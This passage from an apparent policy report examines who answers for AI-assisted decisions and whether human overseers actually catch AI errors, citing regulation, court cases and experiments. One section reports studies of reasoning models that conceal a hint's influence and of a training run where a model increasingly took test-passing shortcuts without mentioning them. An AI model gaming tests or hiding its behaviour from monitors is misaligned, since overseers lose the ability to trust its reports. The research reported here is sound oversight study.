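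In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, which failed immediately and locked many customers out. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 under a conduct rule that requires senior managers to take reasonable steps. He had relied on assurances from the company building the system, which belonged to the same group as TSB, without making sure that TSB properly checked whether the company was ready.

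A manager who buys an AI system is in much the same position as Abarca, although his case did not involve AI. Abarca didn't need to understand every line of code to ask for better evidence that the system would work. The regime has no separate senior role for AI, so responsibility usually falls to the head of technology or the head of the business that uses the system. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to explain by the end of the year how much assurance it expects these managers to have.

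A public register lists senior managers and their roles, although their statements of responsibilities are not public. So a customer can find out who runs a bank's technology, but not whether that person is responsible for the software that refused a loan. Australia introduced a similar regime for banks in 2018, and Ireland introduced one in 2024.

### Rules for ministries and agencies

The British defence ministry has adopted part of this model. Its directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, published in 2024, requires the ministry's main organisations to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who oversees how they apply the ministry's ethical principles to AI. This puts a senior person in charge before a project goes wrong. But the directive is an internal policy and does not give anyone outside the ministry, including civilians harmed by a system, a right to question the officer.

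In Britain, each of the largest government projects has a senior responsible owner. The government publishes the owner's name and letter of appointment, and a parliamentary committee can call the owner to explain their own decisions. A parliament could require the same for major AI systems.

In the United States, the White House's Office of Management and Budget set rules for civilian agencies in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. Each agency must designate a chief AI officer. The memorandum also gave agencies a year to introduce minimum safeguards for high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. These safeguards include testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, trained operators and suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, people must also be able to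 appeal and have a human review their case promptly.

The chief AI officer can waive these safeguards in writing, for example if they would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report waivers to the White House and publish a summary of them. This helps accountability because each waiver can be traced to an official who deliberately chose to grant it. The memorandum is less precise about oversight. It requires agencies to arrange oversight but lets them decide who does it, and it does not entitle the person affected to know the overseer's name.

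### An overseer or an accountable executive?

| Rule | Who must be involved | Must someone record the name? | Do affected people get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general oversight | Trained natural persons | No | No |
| AI Act, biometric identification | Two people who confirm each match, unless a law waives this | Yes, in the system's logs | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person who can intervene, under most exceptions | No | No |
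| UK 2025 Act | A person who is meaningfully involved or can intervene later | No | No |
| UK Senior Managers Regime | An approved senior manager | Yes, with the regulator | Name and role, on a public register |
| UK defence directive | A senior officer | Yes, by appointment | No |
| US memorandum | A chief AI officer and suitable overseers | The officer, by designation | No |

An overseer can notice that the software has confused two claimants and stop a letter before it reaches the wrong family. No executive can do this for thousands of cases. But the overseer usually cannot change the software, hire more staff or end the contract, so if the system keeps making the same mistake, the overseer can at best keep correcting it. Andrews, in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, quotes the economist Johannes Walter's warning that many people treat oversight as a "panacea" and stop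 worrying once a human reviews the results.

An accountable executive has the opposite strengths. She can refuse to buy a system without good evidence, limit each overseer's workload and withdraw the system if errors increase. Since her responsibilities are recorded before anything goes wrong, she cannot easily claim afterwards that someone else was responsible. But she learns about individual errors only if someone reports them, and the average error rate may look acceptable to her even when a small group of claimants suffers most of the errors.

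The software may still harm someone even if she fulfils her duty to take reasonable steps, so a responsibility gap can remain.

A benefits agency needs to name both an overseer, who can catch errors as they come up, and an executive, because a junior overseer named alone might be made a scapegoat. The overseer also needs a way to tell the executive that the system is failing. If the agency records those warnings and the executive's replies, a court or parliamentary committee can see whether the executive knew about the problem and what she did.

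### Does personal responsibility change conduct?

Some of the best evidence that personal liability affects managers comes from nineteenth-century banking. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, studied New England in the 1860s and 1870s, when new laws protected bankers' family property from their creditors, but only if the bankers had married after the laws changed. Banks whose managers had this protection borrowed more relative to their capital, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. This suggests that executives take fewer risks when they may have to pay for failure, although losing part of a family fortune is a much greater threat than a fine of £81,620.

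Evidence about the modern regime is weaker. When the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated it in 2020, most of the firms and senior managers surveyed thought the regime had improved behaviour. But they were answering their own regulator, and there were no comparable British banks outside the regime.

How well overseers do their job depends a lot on what they have to answer for. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed experiments in which people expected to justify their judgements. People thought more carefully when they learned before deciding that they would have to explain how they reached the decision, and did not know what their audience wanted to hear. If they learned this after committing themselves, they tended to look for arguments in their own defence.

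*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) similarly found that students in a simulated cockpit who had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer mistakes in following the computer than those who had to answer for something else or for nothing. An earlier study of professional pilots, by a team that included Mosier and Skitka, found no such benefit from telling pilots that they would be accountable. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation did better. Assigning responsibility on paper may therefore add little for professionals who know that their work matters.

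A common objection is that people who fear blame will protect themselves at other people's expense, and there is good evidence of this in medicine. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) studied American military hospitals, where a rule prevented service members, but not their families, from suing over their own treatment. It found that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Doctors who could be sued seem to have done extra work that mainly protected themselves.

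In an office that uses AI, the equivalent is paperwork, such as a form certifying that an official has considered each recommendation. British financial firms have long complained about the cost of documenting their managers' responsibilities, and in July 2025 the government proposed reforms intended to halve the burden of the regime that requires it.

The objection is a good reason to simplify the forms, but a weak one for abandoning personal responsibility. A court cannot judge a decision without some record of it, and the TSB case shows that a regulator can consider more than the documents. Abarca had received written assurances that the new system would be ready, but the regulator fined him because he had not made sure that anyone checked those assurances. Managers will collect signed forms if regulators accept them as proof of reasonable steps, but they have a reason to read overseers'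 error reports if regulators ask how they responded to them.

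## What the responsible person has to know

An overseer has to notice an error before she can report it, and an executive has to know how the system normally behaves to judge her report. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists epistemic access, or knowing enough to see a risk and how to reduce it, as one of four conditions for effective oversight. Under the other three, the overseer also needs causal power over the system or its effects, self-control and fitting intentions. Self-control means that she can decide on any available action and carry it out. Fitting intentions means that she wants to reduce risks while giving due weight to the interests of users and other people.

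Suppose a woman oversees a factory robot whose arm is about to hit a worker. If she presses the stop button and it does not work, she lacks only causal power. If the worker is outside her camera's view, she lacks only epistemic access. If she sees him and knows what the button does but freezes in panic, she lacks self-control. If she leaves the robot running to meet a production target, she has the wrong intentions for the job.

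Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. An effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible person who also has fitting intentions. The woman who cares only about her target is fully responsible for the injury but would not be an effective overseer, much like the commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon. In the other versions of the case, she is not responsible at that moment, although whoever should have repaired the button or moved the camera may be.

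They also think a job can be so dull that a normal person cannot keep their mind from wandering, which takes away self-control. By that test, Uber may have weakened Rafaela Vasquez's self-control, and so her responsibility, by leaving her alone in the car for hours. But she also chose to look at her phone.

The power and knowledge a responsible person needs depend on the setting, and nobody needs to know everything. An employer can usually provide a stop button more easily than knowledge, partly because the person needs several kinds of knowledge.

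### Five kinds of knowledge

The overseer has to know what the system is for and where it tends to fail. A radiologist who knows that a program learned only from scans of adults will check its results for children more closely. The overseer also has to know what information the system uses. Sterz and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires overseers to be able to interpret a system's output but does not mention its input. A doctor may understand what an urgency score means without knowing that it ignores the patient's blood test.

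The responsible person also has to know what the system is doing now. In 1995, Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied how pilots keep track of a flight, set out a theory that divides this knowledge, called situation awareness, into three levels. At the first level, a person perceives the relevant facts; at the second, they understand what the facts mean for the task; and at the third, they predict what will happen next. The overseer of a delivery drone might see that the battery is at 30% and the wind is rising, understand that the drone is using power faster than planned, and predict that it will not get home.

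People can perceive the facts and still misunderstand them, as the operators at Three Mile Island did when they read the water level in the wrong tank. But when Endsley and Debra Jones analysed aviation incident reports in 1996, they classified about three-quarters of the errors in situation awareness as failures to perceive the facts. If the same is true of people overseeing AI, many of them need a better display, or more time to look at it, more than they need better judgement.

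A system can be working normally and still produce a wrong output. In 2022, the philosophers Stefan Buijsman and Herman Veluwenkamp, working on TU Delft's *Project 6*, argued that users who cannot verify an output need information that counts against it. This may be a reason to distrust the system in a particular case, for example because a claimant is self-employed and the software was trained only on data about employees. It can also be independent evidence that the answer is wrong, such as a payslip that contradicts the income on file. Without either, these users cannot tell when to intervene.

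Even when an output is clearly wrong, the overseer has to know what else an intervention would affect. Moving one patient up a waiting list moves others down. Switching off a benefits system the day before payments are due may delay thousands of correct payments.

Finally, people need to know what their duty is. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), people with expertise in psychology or computer science oversaw an AI system that had graded students' answers. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They had a better experience when they focused on borderline grades or the system's known weaknesses. Afterwards they asked for a clearer understanding of their role and tasks. They did not have enough time if their duty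 was to catch every wrong grade, but checking a sample might have been enough if it was to find out whether the system was generally too generous.

An accountable executive needs all five kinds of knowledge too, but about the system as a whole.

| Kind of knowledge | What an overseer needs | What an executive needs |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and weaknesses | Which cases to examine closely | How often the system fails, and for whom |
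| What it is doing now | The state of the current case | Trends over weeks or months |
| Whether an output is wrong | Evidence about this case | Whether overseers can recognise wrong outputs |
| What an intervention would cause | The effect on this person and others in the queue | The effect of withdrawing the system |
| Own duty | What to check, when to act and whom to tell | What to test before approval and when to withdraw it |

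The executive needs to know whether the radiologists can spot the program's mistakes, even if he can't read a scan himself. Otherwise, he doesn't know whether the hospital has any real oversight.

### Training, test results and logs

People who see a system's errors during training can get better at recognising them later, according to research that Sterz and colleagues cite. Training should therefore include examples of wrong outputs as well as instructions for using the software. The main limitation of this training is that trainers can show only the errors they already know about.

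An executive depends more on test results, which can mislead if the tests were done somewhere else. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a widely used program that warns hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer, Epic, had reported accuracy scores between 0.76 and 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The program scored 0.63 on Michigan's patients. It missed 67% of those who had sepsis, though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

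Logs record what a system did and when, so they are useful for finding patterns. The head of the research group whose AI agent kept declining meetings could learn from a month's log that it refused students far more often than colleagues. But somebody has to think of comparing the two groups, and a list of refusals does not show why the agent refused.

### Do explanations help people spot errors?

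Many AI systems now offer an explanation with each answer. A useful explanation should lead people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. If they accept more of both, the explanation has only made them more trusting.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with five groups of 25 high-school graduates. Each participant saw eight hard problems in mathematics, physics or chemistry, with answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Half the answers were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they correctly judged right or wrong.

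| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

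Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this for one-sided arguments, which led participants to accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones. The evidence against the full reasoning is weaker, because compared with people who saw no explanation, participants who saw it accepted more right answers and about as many wrong ones. Participants who saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, about seven fewer than those who saw no explanation. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so this difference could be partly due to chance.

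What people already knew made a bigger difference. Among participants who saw no explanation, those who said they knew the solution to a problem judged the AI's answer correctly 80% of the time, compared with 46.7% for those who said they could not solve it. A benefits office may gain more from an overseer who knows the benefit rules than from software that gives better explanations.

People are also poor judges of which explanations are informative. Participants found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with only 56.5% for DeepSeek R1's own reasoning. But a different model wrote the argument after R1 had answered, so it was not a record of how R1 reached the answer.

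Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a similar difference between how useful an explanation seems and how much it helps. In an experiment with 80 people, one group saw an AI's solutions to maths problems broken into separate steps, each with the information needed to check it. The other group saw ordinary written reasoning. People who saw the separate steps rated them easier to use and more useful, but correctly judged 62% of the solutions, against 68% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The step-by-step format was about three times as long, which may have cancelled out its advantages.

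*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a 2026 study of AI advice based on several types of input, measured how often people followed right advice and overrode wrong advice. Explanations improved this rate slightly, by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one overall recommendation and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of input. Explanations did not make people measurably worse at overriding wrong advice, but splitting the advice up did, so giving an overseer more detail can backfire.

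The computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld offer a plausible reason for these mixed results. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only when it helps people verify the answer. An official can compare a statement such as "the claimant's March payslip shows £900" with the payslip, but a fluent paragraph about the claimant's overall risk gives the official nothing to check.

### Sources and confidence scores

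*PaperTrail* (2026) reports earlier research in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources they could check made them rely less on wrong ones.

If an AI system's confidence scores are accurate, it is right in nine out of ten cases where it reports 90% confidence. Such scores help an overseer decide where to spend time, but they do not show which answers are wrong. Palod and colleagues describe an earlier study in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's real accuracy but did not make their decisions more accurate. They also cite research showing that language models often overstate their confidence, particularly on questions that require specialist knowledge.

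Some systems use uncertainty to decide which cases a person should see. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the system produces a set of answers that will contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The system proceeds on its own if the set contains only one answer, and a person chooses if it contains several. For some tasks, this has produced more accurate decisions than letting people choose from every possible answer. But the overseer never sees the cases in which the system's only answer is wrong, so somebody still has to check a sample of the single-answer cases.

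### What written reasoning leaves out

A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of why it gave a particular answer, though it seems to offer an overseer an explanation that a confidence score cannot. Researchers can show this by adding a misleading hint to a question, for example that an expert thinks the answer is B. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

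*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 reasoning models. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in the answer it gave the user. In another 11.8%, it mentioned the hint in neither. An overseer who read only the answers would have missed the hint's influence in about two-thirds of the cases. Many overseers can read little beyond the answers, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries of their models' reasoning.

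Reasoning can also be readable without having affected the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much individual reasoning steps contributed to a model's final answer. When a question came with a hint, the model gave the suggested answer 95% of the time, compared with 37% without the hint. Most of the reasoning it wrote when given the hint made no measurable difference to the answer. An overseer could check every step of such reasoning and learn little about why the model gave that answer.

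Training can make the record worse. A model in training is scored on its results, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Sometimes this is a shortcut, such as code that recognises a test and returns the expected result without doing the work. In October 2026, Google described a small training run, separate from its production models, in which the scoring also put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Under such pressure, a model that writes about its shortcut can score worse than one that takes the same shortcut without mentioning it.

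Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that exposing the reasoning to the scoring process caused the change.

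Reading the reasoning was still worthwhile, since the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts even at the end of the run. An overseer who finds a shortcut mentioned there has good reason to investigate, but finding none is only weak evidence that the model did not take one.

### When is ignorance an excuse?

Taken literally, the conditions of Sterz and colleagues would let people avoid responsibility by staying ignorant. An executive who never opens the test results lacks epistemic access, so he would not be responsible for harm that reading them could have helped him prevent. The tracing condition is stricter because it also covers someone who was in a position to understand the system but did not.

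Philosophers call ignorance culpable when a person is to blame for it. In a 1983 article, *Culpable Ignorance*, Holly Smith describes a doctor who blinds a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen. The doctor does not know about the danger, but would have known if he had read the latest issue of his medical journal, as he should have. Nothing he does at the bedside seems wrong to him. If he is to blame, it is because he failed to read the journal earlier.

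Michael Zimmerman argued in 1997 that this kind of blame is rarer than we think. On his view, the doctor is to blame for his ignorance only if it goes back to something he believed was wrong when he did it. The doctor is blameless if he sincerely thought he could skip that issue, and an executive is blameless if she honestly believed the supplier's tests were good enough.

William FitzPatrick replied to arguments of this kind in 2008. He thinks we can blame people who could reasonably have been expected to find out but didn't because of faults such as laziness or overconfidence. This is a better standard for people in official roles. An executive whose job includes approving software has accepted a duty to ask whether it works, and sincerely believing that it does is a poor defence for not asking. British regulators likewise did not have to show that TSB's Carlos Abarca knew the supplier's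 assurances were wrong.

Some people avoid a test because they fear what it will show. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court held that a company can count as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it.

The duty to find out can exist even if there turns out to be nothing wrong. South Wales Police used facial recognition software to search crowds for people on watchlists. The supplier would not reveal details of its training data, which it considered commercially confidential. In 2020, the English Court of Appeal had no clear evidence that the software was biased by race or sex, but it ruled that the police had broken their legal duty to consider equality because they had not taken reasonable steps to find out. The court understood why the supplier wanted secrecy, but held that this did not release the police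 from their duty.

Someone who fails to investigate is not to blame for everything that follows. If no reasonable test would have revealed the fault, the executive was careless, but his carelessness did not cause the harm. An investigator therefore has to ask what a reasonable test would have shown, and the answer may be uncertain.

Overseers are usually less to blame for what they don't know, because they cannot order tests or demand data from a supplier. An official who ignores a payslip in the file is still to blame for not knowing the claimant's income, but one who has 15 seconds for each case may have no fair chance to open the file. The executive who set that pace should have known this, and could have found out before deployment by testing overseers at the same pace on past cases with known answers.

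The same duty applies to a system's written reasoning. The gaps in such reasoning are now public knowledge, so an executive who approves a system based only on what it writes is taking a risk that he knows or ought to know about.

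## Whether people catch the errors of AI systems

An executive who tests overseers on past cases with known answers has to count both how many of the system's wrong decisions they override and how many of its right ones, because an overseer who rejects everything catches every error but also overrides every right decision.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study yes-or-no judgements based on imperfect evidence, such as whether a faint tone has sounded. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. The hit rate, H, is the share of the system's wrong decisions that the overseer overrides, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of correct ones that the overseer overrides.

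Together, these rates show how well the overseer can tell wrong decisions from right ones. This ability is called sensitivity, or d′:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. If d′ is 0, the overseer overrides right and wrong decisions equally often, which is no better than chance.

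The overseer also has a threshold for how suspicious a decision must look before they override it. A lower threshold raises both H and F.

In *Signal Detection Theory*, Wixted (2026) shows why the percentage of correct answers can mislead. Two people look at photographs of faces, half of which they have seen before. The first recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new ones. The second recognises 98% of the old faces but also claims to recognise half of the new ones. The first gets 84% of the answers right and the second 74%, yet both have a d′, a measure of how well they tell old faces from new, of about 2. Their memories are about equally good, but the second person needs less evidence to say that a face is familiar.

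An official who overrides an AI system too readily may only need different instructions, but one who cannot tell the system's good decisions from its bad ones needs more knowledge or better information.

### The break-even rule

Suppose software makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions about benefits and gets 2% of them wrong. An official reviews them all. She corrects 120 of the 200 errors (H = 0.6) but also overturns 980 of the 9,800 right decisions (F = 0.1). With the 80 errors she missed, the office ends up with 1,060 wrong decisions instead of 200, although she caught most of the software's errors and judged 89% of the cases correctly.

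The same calculation works for any error rate, e. Without an overseer, the share of wrong decisions is e. With one, it is the errors the overseer misses, e(1 − H), plus the right decisions the overseer overturns, (1 − e)F. Oversight therefore reduces the number of errors only if

e(1 − H) + (1 − e)F < e

which simplifies to

H/F > (1 − e)/e

When 2% of decisions are wrong, H must be more than 49 times F, but the official's H is only six times her F. The table shows how she would do with better and worse software.

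| Software's error rate | Wrong decisions without her | Wrong decisions with her | H/F needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3,000 | 1,900 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,600 | 4 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1,300 | 9 |
| 2% | 200 | 1,060 | 49 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 1,015 | 199 |

More accurate systems therefore need overseers who are better at telling errors from correct outputs. If a supplier cuts the software's error rate from 20% to 2% and the official keeps working the same way, she goes from helping to doing harm.

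Telling her to be more cautious would prevent most of the harm but would not make her useful. Her sensitivity (d′) is about 1.5. In the simplest version of signal detection theory, someone with that sensitivity could at best correct about 8 errors here while overturning about 5 right decisions, which would leave 197 errors instead of 200.

The rule assumes that every override reverses the decision, so that overriding a wrong decision always corrects it, and that all errors are equally serious. Neither assumption always holds. For example, an official who doubts a decision might ask for a payslip before changing anything, and a false alarm would then only cause a delay.

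### Too much trust, too little, or only when it suits

Automation bias makes people less likely to catch an AI system's errors. They may follow a wrong recommendation, or miss a problem because the system did not warn them. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

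Officials do not always defer to a machine in this way. In three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc showed people a prediction of teachers' performance that other evidence contradicted. Some participants believed an algorithm had made the prediction, and others believed a human expert had. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

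The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance, from either the algorithm or the expert, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. They did not find it in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. That experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, which would mean that the bias can change.

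Dutch police officers were similarly selective about recommendations from a mock crime-prediction system in *‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023). They trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their own professional judgement. Such officers can correct the system when they know better, but they will see no reason to object when its recommendations reflect their own prejudice.

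The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested professionals who knew that an AI system might discriminate. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much borrowed money to repay, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

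One group chose without help. A second group had advice from an AI system that ignored gender and nationality. A third had advice from a system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this third group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. Those who chose without a system's help favoured women and Germans. Those who used the fair system no longer favoured women, and those who used the discriminatory one favoured men. The fair system did not reduce the preference for Germans.

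Participants picked the system's preferred applicant only about 55% of the time even when it rated that person clearly higher, so they were not obeying it blindly. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine, rather than automation bias. The advice still changed whom they chose. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system. The EU's AI Act requires providers to make overseers aware of automation bias but mentions none of these other problems.

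An AI recommendation can also change how people judge the evidence without making them more or less accurate. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people in Britain whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, some saw recommendations from an AI model that was right 70% of the time, and some got help exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much evidence as people working alone, but they took 48.5 seconds per set, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation.

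Benk and Miller warn that a lower threshold could lead a forensic analyst to accuse more innocent people. A lower threshold would be an improvement in tasks where a miss is worse than a false alarm, since the people working alone were very reluctant to say yes. Benk and Miller also infer that experts are as susceptible as novices, because participants who knew more about the task did not have a different threshold. This is weak evidence about professionals, as the participants were members of the public solving word puzzles.

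### Overseers at work

Studies of real decisions also have mixed results. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues examined a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software scored the risk to each child that callers reported. A technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow these than the correct ones, even though nobody had told them about the fault. Besides the scores, they could use what the caller had said and the family's records.

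Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied bail decisions in which American judges could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they did, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed it in both accuracy and fairness. An average across all judges would hide this difference, so a court that wants useful oversight needs to know which judges override well.

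Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies from around the world and concluded that people are unable to perform the oversight these policies require. Green argues that such policies create a false sense of security, because they make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for it.

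The hotline staff are a counterexample to the claim that people cannot catch the errors of automated systems, and Sterz and colleagues point to other operators who did. But Green's proposed remedy does not depend on overseers always failing. Before an agency could adopt an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and the public would then have a chance to review this justification. In effect, agencies would have to measure H and F before promising that a human will catch the errors.

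### Are people and AI better together?

The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' own privacy regulator, lists common assumptions about oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). One is that humans and machines work better together. The largest test of that idea is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared people and AI working together with whichever of the two did better alone.

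On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, though they did better than people alone, by 0.64. The result depended heavily on which was better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed both, beating people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Adding people to an AI that was better than them lowered its performance by 0.54.

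In one of the experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People judged 55% of the reviews correctly on their own and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. They identified 81% of the birds correctly on their own and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference across the experiments.

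These were mostly laboratory tasks with older AI systems. Newer systems are more accurate, so more tasks fall into the category where people made the results worse. This probably makes the finding more worrying.

### The case for leaving the AI alone

If people make a better system worse, that is an argument for removing them. A study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, and summarised in *Building Medical Superintelligence*, seems to support it. Microsoft's AI system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians each worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system made the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

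The study compared doctors with the AI but did not test how well they could oversee it. It therefore doesn't show how many of the system's wrong diagnoses they would have noticed, or how many right ones they would have rejected. It also did not test the system on real patients or compare it with the specialists who would normally see the hardest cases.

Even so, the break-even rule suggests that these physicians would have struggled to improve on the system. With an error rate of 17%, H would have to be about 4.9 times F to break even if doctors who rejected a wrong diagnosis always found the right one. If they found it only 36% of the time, as in the study, H would have to be nearly 14 times F. The true figure could be higher, because the cases the AI gets wrong may be unusually hard.

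A person who is less accurate than an AI system can still help if they make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than people or AI systems alone, because their errors differed and tended to cancel out. This is a good reason to collect a doctor's opinion before showing them the AI's, but less clearly a reason to give the doctor the final decision, since no single member of a group can overrule the rest.

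### Errors that matter more than others

The argument for leaving the AI alone also assumes that all errors are equally harmful. Suppose all 10,000 decisions in the benefits example were to stop a family's payments, and that wrongly stopping payments does ten times as much harm as wrongly continuing them. The required ratio then falls from 49 to 4.9, so the official's ratio of 6 is high enough. She still increases the number of wrong decisions, but most of the remaining ones leave a family with money it should not have had. Statistics cannot settle whether ten is the right number, so somebody has to make that political choice.

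People often want a human overseer to catch unfair errors, but these are hard to see one case at a time. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses an example in which ten men and ten women apply for a job, and software selects four of the men and three of the women for interviews. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's. Even if the software's provider has set a minimum ratio that this result fails to meet, the overseer or their supervisor may still have to judge whether the result is unfair. It is unclear whether the provider's standard binds them.

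Nobody could detect this by reading one application. Even all 20 are too few, because inviting one more woman would remove the difference, so an overseer would need results from many rounds of hiring. Langer, Baum and Schlicker add that someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can detect unfairness. Unfair errors are therefore a stronger reason to have an analyst study the system's results over months than to have an official approve each decision.

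Accuracy is not the only reason to involve people. Busuioc argues that when software informs an official's decision, people remain responsible for using it. A claimant may also reasonably want to speak to someone who can listen, give reasons and answer for the result. But respect for claimants is a poor reason to accept the 860 wrong decisions that the official in the example adds.

An appeal to a person can provide much the same benefit at a lower cost. People are more likely to appeal if the decision was wrong, so the reviewer sees a higher proportion of errors. If the software is wrong in 30% of the cases that reach appeal, our official would reduce the number of errors as long as H is more than about 2.3 times F. Appeals do not help people who never make one, including the many Australians who had no way of knowing that their Robodebt debts were unlawful.

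### How to catch more errors

Organisations can get the same advantage without waiting for complaints by sending overseers only the doubtful cases. Suppose the benefits software flags 500 of its 10,000 decisions as uncertain, and these include 150 of the 200 errors. The same official would correct 90 of those errors and overturn 35 right decisions, leaving 145 wrong decisions. She leaves fewer wrong decisions by reviewing this 5% of cases than by reviewing all of them. The method works only if the decisions the software flags are more likely to be wrong than the rest, and here it still misses 50 errors among the 9,500 decisions she never sees.

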